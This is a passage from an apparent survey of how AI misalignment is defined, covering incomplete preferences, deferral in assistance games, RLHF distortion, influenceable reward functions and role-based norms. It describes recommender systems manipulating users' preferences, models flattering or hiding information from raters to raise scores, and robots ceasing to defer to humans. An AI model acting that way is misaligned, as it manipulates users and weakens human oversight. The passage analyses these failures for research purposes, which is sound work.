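Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't use an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. One alternative is to leave some pairs unranked. He proves that at least two of the conditions must then be only partly satisfied, meaning that their pairs are left unranked instead of ranked the wrong way. If only P1 and P4 were unranked, the other three conditions would still make P4 better than P1 by transitivity, so the pair would be ranked after all. Leaving P2 and P3 unranked as well removes the contradiction.

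The other alternative is to assign a probability that one outcome is better than another. If n conditions form a circle, at least one has a probability of at least 1/n of being violated. This is because any complete ordering violates at least one of them, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. For the four populations, this minimum is 25 per cent. Eckersley notes that this approach is compatible with a correct complete ordering that nobody knows.

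An objective learned from people is still subject to the theorems. If it ranks every pair, it violates one of the conditions, no matter who supplied the data.

Someone who believes in complete orderings can still reject one of the four conditions. Some philosophers, for instance, accept that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a million excellent ones. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build that view into an AI system while people disagree about it so deeply. That disagreement is a good reason to design cautiously, but it doesn't show that the true ordering of populations has gaps. An incomplete ordering doesn't fully satisfy the four conditions either.

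He also admits that the hardest problem is what a system should do when its options are unranked. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal or do research to break the tie. He thinks none of these is ideal, though some will work in particular applications.

### How forced choices hide incomparability

Asking a person seems the safest of these, but whether an AI system has reason to ask may depend on how it has learned from earlier answers. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies this in an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to maximise a human's utility, which it must learn from the human's choices. The robot can carry out a new action, keep the status quo, or defer to the human, who then approves the action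 or switches the robot off.

The first assumption is that the human has one utility function. If the human always chooses correctly, a robot that is uncertain about that function does best by deferring. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about the function, it never does best by deferring, because deferring only gives the human a chance to choose wrongly.

Then they give the human two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, and suppose that someone forces her to choose between options that are incomparable to her. She settles each choice by weighing the functions on the spot, as w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, with a weight w that varies from one occasion to the next. Let t be the average weight and τ its standard deviation. When τ is small, the probability that she picks x over y is approximately

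Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ · |d₁ − d₂|) ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the advantages of x over y on the two functions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For Ana, let u₁ reflect what she says and u₂ what she does, and let the weight on u₁ have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Plan B is better than the baseline by 4 on u₁ and worse by 2 on u₂. The formula gives Φ(0.4/0.6), so she picks plan B about 75 per cent of the time. She makes no mistakes, but a robot that assumes a single utility function would conclude that she slightly prefers plan B and chooses wrongly one time in four. If a plan were better than the baseline by 0.4 on both functions, its average weighted advantage would be the same, but she would pick it every time.

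A robot that is certain of its conclusions will stop deferring to a perfectly rational human, because forced choices have made her look error-prone. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by showing people two answers and making them pick one. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and giving the robot a list of payoffs, one for each utility function, which it compares only by dominance. In a small simulated example, they recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices of this kind, up to changes that preserve the order of the options.

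With these changes, they prove that no other action dominates deferring to a rational human. But acting without permission may also be undominated. Suppose the assistant knows all three readings of Ana and is considering plan B. If it defers and she keeps the status quo because plan B isn't unambiguously better, the payoffs are (5, 5, 5). If it carries out plan B immediately, they are (9, 3, 6). Neither list dominates the other, so the assistant has no reason to ask her. Making deferral the rule for contested cases requires a further principle.

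### Why multi-objective agents miss hard choices

Many AI systems already pursue several objectives at once, but Wang argues that they still don't recognise incomparable options. The simplest systems combine their objectives into one score with fixed weights, as when a self-driving car's software adds up weighted scores for safety, comfort and progress. A single score, like a single utility function, ranks every pair of options.

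Other systems look for the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates, but this also fails to identify hard choices. Preventing a genocide and eating a piece of cake can both be on the front, because the cake is better for someone's enjoyment of dessert, but nobody finds that choice hard. Two baskets of fruit can both be on the front even if the buyer considers them exactly equally good. Objectives often conflict, but this only sometimes makes options incomparable.

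The criteria for the three-way verdict can't simply be everything that anyone cares about. If "enjoyment of dessert" is a criterion by itself, the verdict on preventing a genocide is "contested". Each criterion has to be a complete point of view that already weighs dessert against genocide reasonably. Wang builds on a proposal by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

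Wang suggests an ensemble of reward models with slightly different weights, which ranks one option above another only when all the models agree. Suppose an agent is choosing a holiday for someone who cares about cost and architecture. Lisbon scores 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8.

| Option | Score if cost has a weight of 0.4 | Score if cost has a weight of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
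| Lisbon | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Barcelona | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper (8.5 for cost) | 6.4 | 7.1 |

The models rank the two cities differently, and they still do after Lisbon gets slightly cheaper, so the ensemble reproduces the small-improvement argument. Both models rank preventing the genocide above the cake. The ensemble has the same mathematical structure as the set of utility functions in Dubra and colleagues' theorem. Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and doesn't test it.

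It is unclear where the ensemble's range of permissible weights would come from. It can't be read directly from people's choices, because someone who picks Lisbon may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily between incomparable cities, or may have formed a preference while deciding. Benavoli and colleagues would add an "incomparable" button, but Wang doubts that ordinary people can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. Wang also thinks that relying on a few experts who can would be undemocratic. This problem seems serious but not hopeless, because researchers could ask about small improvements instead of asking people to identify incomparability themselves. If someone can't choose between two options, and still can't after one gets slightly better, they probably didn't consider the options equal, though they may have been uncertain which was better.

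Wang's argument applies most directly to systems that explicitly optimise objectives. He accepts that it may not apply to large language models. These models can write that a choice is hard, but he thinks they are predicting what a person would say, and he knows of no study showing that they distinguish incomparable options from equal ones.

### Too many criteria, and the choice of baseline

Even if the criteria are complete points of view, a large number of them may agree on almost nothing. Suppose that each criterion is equally likely to rank an outcome above or below the baseline, independently of the others. With k criteria, the probability that the outcome is contested is 1 − 2/2ᵏ, which is 75 per cent for three criteria and 99.8 per cent for ten. Reasonable views of what is good for a person are far from independent, since nearly all of them count injury and poverty as bad. The real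 proportion of contested outcomes should therefore be much lower, though adding criteria can never reduce it.

One odd criterion is enough to block a verdict. If we add a fourth reading, on which Ana values novelty above everything and plan C scores 9 against 5 for the baseline, plan C becomes contested. Removing a reading can also produce a verdict. Without the reading based on what she does, plan B is unambiguously better than the baseline. Someone has to decide which readings count, much as Steiner has to decide which models of a person are admissible.

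The dependence has limits, however. Adding or removing criteria can turn a clear verdict into a contested one, or the reverse, but it can't turn "better" directly into "worse" as long as some criterion that ranks the two options strictly stays in the set. Two people whose sets share such a criterion may disagree about whether an outcome is contested, but neither will call it unambiguously better while the other calls it unambiguously worse. Under the usual definition, by contrast, changing V can reverse a verdict completely. (An AI system that can change the criteria themselves, for instance by changing what Ana endorses, raises a separate problem.)

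The baseline also affects the verdicts. Suppose Ana would have had a terrible evening without the assistant, with scores of 1, 2 and 0 on the three readings. Plan C, which scores 2, 3 and 1, would then be unambiguously better than the baseline. Turner's condition has the same difficulty, because a system that destroys everything would not count as obstructing anyone if another AI system was about to do the same.

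The requirement to avoid dominated options helps here because it doesn't depend on a baseline. Plan C is worse than plan A on every reading, whatever would have happened otherwise. The requirement does depend on which options were available, since an assistant that considers plan A and rejects it fails in a way that an assistant unable to think of plan A does not.

Finally, the three-way verdict offers little guidance about contested options. Choosing the option whose worst score is highest would favour plan A, but it requires a common scale for the readings. The lack of guidance is a real problem for a decision method, but less of one for a definition of misalignment, which can leave some cases undecided and still identify clear failures.

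### The money-pump argument

Critics argue that incomplete preferences are irrational because a trader could exploit someone who has them. Suppose someone has an offer from a law firm with a €1,000 bonus. She also knows of a place in an orchestra, which she can't rank against the law firm's offer, with or without the bonus. A trader proposes three exchanges.

1. She gives up the law firm's offer with the bonus for the place in the orchestra. The two are unranked, so she has no objection.
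2. She gives up the place in the orchestra for the law firm's offer without the bonus. These are also unranked, so again she has no objection.
3. She pays the trader €900 to restore the €1,000 bonus, which is a clear improvement.

She now has the offer she started with and €900 less, and the trader can begin again. With complete preferences, she would have refused one of the first two exchanges. If she ranks the orchestra at least as high as the law firm with the bonus, she prefers the orchestra to the law firm without the bonus and refuses the second exchange. Otherwise she prefers the law firm with the bonus to the orchestra and refuses the first.

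Incomplete preferences permit her to make the first two exchanges but don't require her to. This makes the argument weaker than the money pump against circular preferences, which Aryal describes, where every exchange looks like an improvement. She can also protect herself with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already given up. Under this policy she refuses the second exchange, because she gave up the same offer with a bonus. She keeps the place in the orchestra, which is no worse than what she began with. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended this reply in discussions of AI systems.

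The policy has drawbacks. She must remember what she has given up, so an AI system that loses its memory between exchanges, or hands its task to another system without a record, loses the protection. Her choices also depend on a past that no longer affects what she can get. Another person with the same preferences and the same place in the orchestra, who never had the bonus, may accept the law firm's offer that she must refuse. Each exchange may also add to the options she has to refuse, so over a long series she can come to behave like someone with complete preferences, although which preferences those are depends on the order of the exchanges.

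Someone who accepts only unambiguous improvements can miss gains that require several steps. Suppose one opportunity improves her situation by 3 on one criterion and worsens it by 1 on another, and a second opportunity does the reverse. If she considers each opportunity separately, she refuses both, even though accepting both would leave her 2 better off on each criterion. To avoid this loss, she has to judge whole plans instead of single choices.

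Judging whole plans brings her closer to having a single utility function. If she can also choose plans at random, any plan that no other plan dominates maximises some weighted sum of her criteria, so an observer could describe her as maximising one function. But many different weights would protect her equally well, and her preferences don't determine which are correct. The money-pump argument may give an AI system a reason to act as if it had a single utility function, but the system's designers can't use it to work out which function is V.

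## Standards that differ between people and change over time

Even if everyone has a utility function at each moment, people disagree with one another and their preferences change, so two of the four reasons for doubting V remain.

### The chance that two people's goals conflict

One response to disagreement is to define misalignment as a property of a population, which can include people and AI systems. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) does this by adapting a measure of controversy from computational social science. It divides life into problem areas, such as grocery shopping or road safety, and assumes that each agent has at most one goal in each. Any two goals have a probability of being incompatible, from 0 if they fit together perfectly to 1 if they exclude each other. Misalignment in a problem area is the probability that two different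 agents, drawn at random, hold incompatible goals.

If the goals exclude each other, only the sizes of the groups matter. When a population of n agents consists of two opposed groups with n₁ and n₂ members, misalignment is

2 · n₁ · n₂ / [n · (n − 1)].

Suppose that 60 per cent of a large town want to close a street to cars and 40 per cent want to keep it open. The chance of drawing a supporter and then an opponent is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The opposite order is equally likely, so misalignment, the chance that two randomly drawn people disagree, is 0.48. In a committee of five with the same split, it is 0.6 because the same person can't be drawn twice. With two goals, misalignment in a large town is highest, at 0.5, when opinion is evenly split. With k equally popular goals, it approaches (k − 1)/k as the population grows.

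Agents also differ in how much they care about each area, so Kierans and colleagues give each agent a weight between 0 and 1 for each area. They multiply each pair's conflict by the geometric mean of the two agents' weights and average the results over all areas. Two agents can therefore be allies in one area and opponents in another.

In simulations with randomly assigned goals, the misalignment score varied a lot among small populations but settled at a stable value in larger ones. That value depended on the number of goals in each area but not on the number of areas. The score was highest when all goals were equally popular and fell as more agents came to share one goal. If one of two opposed groups gave an area no weight, misalignment in that area disappeared. These results all follow from the formula, so they confirm that the measure works as intended but don't test it against real conflicts.

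Their first case study involves a customer, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. The score is 0.09 for groceries, where all three have similar goals, and 0.42 for household goods, where the recommender encourages impulse purchases that the customer later regrets.

The other case study concerns 1,000 agents, each either a pedestrian or an autonomous vehicle. The problem areas are eight kinds of event that the driving simulator CARLA penalises, from hitting a pedestrian to driving at the wrong speed. Both groups want to avoid all eight but may disagree about how. Kierans and colleagues took the vehicles' weights from the simulator's penalties and estimated the pedestrians' weights themselves. Misalignment peaked when the groups were about equal in size but was low for almost every mix, even with conflict at its maximum.

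Their weights give a peak of only about 0.11. Collisions with pedestrians would score 0.35 by themselves, but the average also includes seven areas that matter much less to pedestrians. Adding more minor areas would lower the score further without making any road safer.

### What the score leaves out

The score measures conflict within a group, not the harm a system does. Suppose 1,000 people share a goal and one powerful AI system has the opposite goal. Only pairs that include the system conflict, so misalignment is 2/1,001, or about 0.002, even if the system can ruin everyone's plans. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores differences in power. Drawing some agents more often than others would partly correct this, but they advise against it because they want the measure to promote fairness.

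A low score is not necessarily good either. A town that unanimously wants something harmful scores 0. The town that disagrees about its street would also score 0 if an AI system persuaded the minority to give up its goal, or if the minority moved away.

The measure doesn't need a reference utility function because it doesn't evaluate outcomes. It may help show where people disagree before anyone chooses a standard, but it can't define what it means for an AI system to go wrong.

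### Average utility as the standard

The average utility of everyone affected is a standard that does evaluate outcomes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use it in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to assess how well a system trained on people's comparisons serves them when they disagree. Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits one reward model to all the comparisons, as if a single "mythical" user had made them.

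In their model, each person gives every option x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1, and picks x over y with probability

σ(β · [u(x) − u(y)]), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The larger β is, the more reliably people pick the option they value more. The distortion of a training method is

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility that the method achieves)

for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 4 means that people may get only a quarter of the average utility they could have had.

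Some distortion is unavoidable, as an example with β = 5 shows. For a fifth of the population, option *a* has a utility of 1 and every other option has 0. For the other four-fifths, *a* has a utility of 0 and every other option has 0.1. Average utility is then 0.2 for *a* and 0.08 for any other option. When people compare *a* with another option, nearly everyone in the minority picks *a*, but so do about 38 per cent of the majority, because their preference is weak. As a result, *a* wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other options are also even, so if each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same whichever option is *a*, and no method can do better than guessing. When there are many options, a guess achieves an average utility of about 0.08, while the best option achieves two and a half times as much.

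In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

if it has one comparison from each person and there are many options. This is close to β/2 when β is large. Methods that see several comparisons from each person might do better by looking for patterns in an individual's answers, but Gölz and colleagues prove the same bound for a wide class of methods that includes the usual ones.

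The table gives their main results for large β. A training method usually has to keep the system close to a reference model, and the last column includes this limit.

| Method | Distortion without the limit | Distortion with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
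| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Between about β and β²/4 | Can grow exponentially with β |

Nash learning looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the limit. It achieves the best possible guarantee. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does much worse under the limit because people may compare some answers far more often than others. The reward model then fits the common comparisons at the expense of the rare ones. If the limit keeps the system away from the common answers, it has to choose among answers that the reward model has misjudged. If the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently, the distortion of reinforcement learning from human feedback can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

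These results restore a reference utility function, now the average of people's utilities, which requires measuring them on a common scale. In the example, the minority's 1 counts for ten times as much as the majority's 0.1, which makes option a the best. If we count people instead, option a is the worst, because four-fifths of the population prefer every other option. Whether a system that avoids option a has failed therefore depends on whether we use the average or the head count, and Gölz and colleagues' mathematics takes the average as given.

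They describe high average utility as a minimal requirement for serving diverse users. That is reasonable if people's utilities are comparable, but even then the average is weak evidence of how a system treats any one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) addresses distortion at the group level.

### The shared case with three people

The table of Ana's evening can also describe a disagreement between people. Suppose Ana shares a flat with Ben and Carla, and the assistant plans their evenings together. The three readings are now the utilities of Ana, Ben and Carla, in that order, and their favourite plans are B, A and D respectively.

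Only one plan can go ahead, so every pair of flatmates conflicts, and their misalignment is 1 on Kierans and colleagues' measure. If we add the assistant as a fourth agent whose goal is plan C, the score is still 1. If the assistant's goal were plan A, the score would fall to 0.83, because one of the six pairs would agree. The score would be the same for plan B or D, so it doesn't help the assistant choose among those three.

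Average utility ranks the plans, but the ranking depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. With the original utilities, plan D is best with an average of 11, almost entirely because of Carla's 25, and plan A is second with 6.3. If we rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, plan A is best with 0.64 and plan D is second with 0.54. Plan C is last on both scales because no flatmate ranks any plan below it.

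### Reward functions that an AI system can change

The flatmates' preferences stay the same whatever the assistant does. A further problem arises when one person's preferences change over time, because the AI system may influence how they change.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. The standard model, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process has a family of reward functions R_θ. The label θ stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI system's action a can change both the outside state s and the cognitive state θ, with probabilities

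T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

Each reward function can evaluate every step, including steps at which the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person can have firm views about whether friends should give him his car keys when he is drunk.

A reward function is reachable if it can occur under some policy. A policy is optimal with respect to a reward function R_θ if no other policy collects more total reward when R_θ is used to evaluate every step. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable reward function.

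Two reward functions can be hackable without causing normative ambiguity, which arises only when they have no best policy in common. The cleaning robot's proxy that leaves out the kitchen is hackable with the true reward once the robot can act at random, but cleaning all three rooms is optimal under both. If an owner's values changed from one to the other, the robot could keep cleaning all three.

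### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Carroll and colleagues' main example is a system that can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His two reward functions are:

| Reward function | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
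| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even when he would enjoy them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he has stopped believing in them. No policy is optimal for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose that Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts three times. The totals depend on which Bob does the evaluating.

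| Policy | Each step evaluated by Bob as he is then | All steps evaluated by natural Bob | All steps evaluated by influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy theories | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always show them | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −300 | 300 |

Real-time reward, in the first column of totals, evaluates each step with the person's reward function at that step, which is attractive because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Over H steps, always showing conspiracy theories earns 100H − 200 and never showing them earns 10H, so from three steps onwards a system that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist against his wishes. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning implicitly maximise real-time reward, because their reward at each step is usually a click or another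 sign of the user's engagement at that moment.

The initial reward objective evaluates every step with the reward function the person had at the start. If Bob starts in his natural state, the best policy is to do nothing. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when developers learn his reward function, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then recovered by chance, the system would influence him to become a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

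Optimising a person's initial reward function can also favour changing that person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. Under his initial reward function, the system does best by pushing him into poetry. He then finds that he hates it and gives every further step a reward of −10, but the system keeps encouraging him.

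### Eight notions of alignment

Real-time and initial reward are two of eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare. The table gives the best policy for Bob under each, assuming he starts in his natural state and there are at least three steps.

| Notion | Standard of evaluation | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The reward function at each step | Show | Favours making people easier to satisfy |
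| Final reward | The reward function at the end | Show | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The reward function at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The reward functions the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Can't help people improve on those reward functions, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the person's natural development unchanged | Do nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
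| Myopic reward | The current reward function, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses later costs |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable reward function, each comparing the policy with inaction | Do nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

The usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore raise its score by flattering raters or hiding information from them, as long as they approve of the answer by the time they rate it.

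A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to change people for the sake of later reward, but it can still gain from influence that works in a single step. Clickbait, for example, earns more engagement immediately but leaves readers disillusioned, an effect that only a system with a longer horizon would take into account. However, a longer horizon also gives the system time for slower kinds of influence and more time to collect reward from them. Carroll and colleagues study cases with two reward functions and one irreversible change between them. They prove that maximising real-time reward over a long enough horizon always favours the change if the change allows a higher long-run average of that reward than is possible without it.

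They conclude that each of the eight notions either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too risk-averse to be practical. They relied on their own judgment about which influence is undesirable, and they expect some readers to disagree. The examples are tiny, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would fail in a real product.

### Influence that every version of a person accepts

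Carroll and colleagues devised ParetoUD to permit influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when R_θ evaluates every step. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ.

ParetoUD then selects a policy that no other unambiguously desirable policy dominates. This is close to the earlier test for an unambiguous improvement on the baseline. Here the criteria are the reward functions of all the people someone might become.

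For Bob, the only policy that passes is inaction. Each time the system shows him a conspiracy theory, it lowers natural Bob's total by 110. In other cases, ParetoUD could let a tutor or a therapy chatbot change someone's outlook, as long as the person would approve both before and after the change.

Approval both before and after a change in standards may not be enough, however. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An assistant can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD selects this policy because every reachable reward function scores it at least as high as inaction. Charlie rated his situation at −1 before the change and rates it at −5 once he is anxious, but ParetoUD does not count this drop because it compares policies under one reward function at a time. Carroll and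 colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. It suggests that ParetoUD can be too permissive as well as too cautious.

Under this definition, when a powerful system can change someone in more ways, more reward functions are reachable, so fewer policies satisfy all of them. Oddly, this means that abilities the system never uses can rule out otherwise acceptable policies.

### The same mathematics with a different story

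Carroll and colleagues also retell Bob's example with an AI personal trainer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. The trainer can nudge her to exercise, which gives her energy, or leave her alone, in which case she stays tired. When tired, Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. When energised, she rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired.

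Diana's case has exactly the same payoffs and transitions as Bob's, but many people who object to influencing Bob would approve of nudging Diana. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot be right about both if the right answers differ. Carroll and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the answers differ, but admit that nudging Diana could be paternalistic.

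One could object that the mathematics leaves out what makes the cases different, such as the falsehoods that Bob comes to believe. Carroll and colleagues agree that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that developers could identify and measure everything relevant. Even if they could, recording Bob's false beliefs would help only if a rule excluded changes caused by false beliefs, and influenced Bob's reward function contains no such rule.

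A defender of real-time reward could reply that the numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, natural Bob should score it far enough below −100 to outweigh whatever influenced Bob gains later. But influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and natural Bob could lower his again. Stopping this would require a common scale for the two Bobs' scores, which is as contentious here as it is between different people.

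Another proposal is to treat the person's cognitive state as part of the state of the world, so that a single reward function covers everything. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible once someone has chosen a notion of alignment, because an ordinary Markov decision process can represent that notion if each state includes the full history. But this works equally well for all eight notions, so it doesn't help people choose among them.

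The problem would also remain if developers were certain about what people want. Carroll and colleagues assume that developers know all of a person's reward functions and how each action changes them. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this knowledge is hard to get, but developers who had it would still need to decide which reward functions count.

### Ana over several evenings

In the example of Ana's assistant, suppose we use only the reading based on what she does, which scores the baseline 5, plan A 6 and plan C 3. If one evening of plan C permanently changed her habits, she would then score plan C 8, the baseline 5, plan A 3, and plans B and D no higher than the baseline.

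Over H evenings, plan A earns 6H in real-time reward if the assistant never changes her. Plan C earns 3 on the first evening and 8 on each later one, so it is ahead from three evenings onwards, when the totals are 19 and 18. Real-time reward then favours plan C, which ranks below doing nothing on all three original readings, while initial reward favours plan A.

ParetoUD rejects plan C because the original Ana objects to it, and plan A because the changed Ana would. It also rejects every mixture of plans, so the assistant does nothing, although plan A would suit Ana as she is and would never change her. The changed Ana, whose objection blocks plan A, will exist only if the assistant carries out plan C. If the developers remove plan C from the assistant's options, no remaining plan can produce the changed Ana, and plan A passes again.

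### Which changes should count

Real people's answers change even when no AI system is trying to influence them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session.

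On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Their answers were most stable when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less stable when the features conflicted. People might have found the conflicting cases incomparable and settled them differently on different days, as in Benavoli and colleagues' model of forced choices. But careless answers to close cases would produce much the same pattern.

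Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Some participants came to rely on fewer features, while others changed in ways that looked random. AI models made 5 to 16 per cent more errors in predicting the choices of participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than in predicting those of stable participants.

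They argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore changes due to tiredness or distraction. The two are hard to distinguish using only people's choices. Someone who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may have grown bored with the task. A two-week study of hypothetical cases does show that developers who learn a reward function in a single session may get a different one a few days later, though it can't show that people's deeper values changed.

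In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) hold that AI systems inevitably shape preferences, and conclude that alignment should mean governing this influence. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. The objection is fair, but they overstate it when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, but it fails ParetoUD whenever another unambiguously desirable policy dominates it.

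Kanwal and Tran instead propose maximising a person's well-being over time while limiting how the system may change the person. One limit caps the conflict between different layers of preference, such as short-term wants and long-term commitments. Another caps how dissatisfied the person is when looking back at the end. On its own, this second limit has the same weakness as final reward, because influenced Bob looks back with approval. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want bounds on manipulation.

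These limits address how people change, which most of the eight notions treat only indirectly. But Kanwal and Tran want to maximise R*(τ), the person's "true experienced well-being" over a whole history τ. They say that nobody can observe it directly and that systems must estimate it. This is again a reference utility function, defined over histories instead of outcomes. They give no method for deciding between people who disagree about what well-being is.

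Societies change as well as individuals. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values shift through cultural drift, from one generation to the next and after abrupt changes in people's circumstances. A personalised assistant that aims to satisfy the preferences it currently infers for a user does not allow for changes in the user or their society. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe how a group's aggregate preferences change. In that case, developers would have to decide how to combine people's preferences and which period's preferences to use. Averaging utility settles only how to combine them, because the system may have shaped the population whose utility is averaged.

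## Judging by norms and roles instead of utilities

Nearly all the definitions so far rank outcomes or policies, by one function or several. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue instead that an AI system should meet the norms of the role it fills, and that the people it affects should be able to agree on those norms.

### Why preferences represent values poorly

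In economics, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it a thin concept because it leaves out the reason for the ordering. They contrast it with thick concepts, such as health, humour and beauty, which both describe and evaluate. They suggest that people construct preferences from thick concepts by first evaluating the options by each relevant value, then weighing those values against one another where possible, and finally deciding. A utility function represents at most the result of the weighing.

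Suppose Ana turns down a party because she promised to phone her mother. A system that records only that she ranked the call above the party may infer that she dislikes parties and keep her at home the following week, even though she has made no promise for that week.

This loss matters little in narrow tasks. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how much quality or comfort they would give up to save money, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can work there. A general assistant has to help across many contexts and over years in which a person's preferences change. For this role they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who

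- doesn't claim to be certain about what the person wants,
- helps with a hard choice by informing the person, without pretending to know which option is better,
- lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and
- respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

They offer these norms as suggestions and say that society will have to settle the details.

When a system affects many people, the best-known argument for combining their utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person has a utility function, that the system has one too, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everyone does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum,

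U(x) = w₁·U₁(x) + w₂·U₂(x) + … + wₙ·Uₙ(x).

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premise that each person has a utility function. They also doubt that any developer able to build an AI that impartially maximises everyone's utility would have an incentive to do so. They prefer that people negotiate norms, because people can agree on a requirement without agreeing on how to rank every outcome. For instance, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a negotiated standard could give the copyright holders a veto.

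### Permitted and forbidden acts

Misalignment can then be defined without ranking outcomes. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let N(h) be the set of acts the standard permits next. A system is misaligned with the standard if, in some situation it can reach, it might choose an act outside N(h).

Because N depends on h, how a system reaches an outcome can matter as well as the outcome itself. Ordinary reward functions handle this badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the wish to keep a promise is hard to express in such a function unless the description of each state includes the relevant history.

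Suppose Ana's assistant has one rule, that it must ask her before it cancels an engagement. Plans A and D cancel a dinner with a friend, while plans B and C cancel nothing. The scores under the three readings stay the same.

| Plan | Compared with the baseline | Under the rule, if the assistant hasn't asked | Under the rule, if it has asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unambiguously better | Forbidden | Permitted |
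| B | Contested | Permitted | Permitted |
| C | Unambiguously worse | Permitted | Permitted |
| D | Contested | Forbidden | Permitted |

If the assistant carries out plan A without asking, it does something wrong even though it gives Ana a better evening on every reading. Someone who prefers to rank outcomes could deduct points from plan A when the assistant hasn't asked, but would have to choose how many, whereas the rule forbids the act without needing a number. A deduction of one point or less on each reading would still leave plan A unambiguously better than the baseline.

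The rule also permits plan C, the worst of the plans, so a reasonable standard for the role needs more than one norm. For example, it could also forbid any plan that every reading ranks below doing nothing. Dominance would then be one of several norms, and the standard would forbid both plan C and the unauthorised version of plan A.

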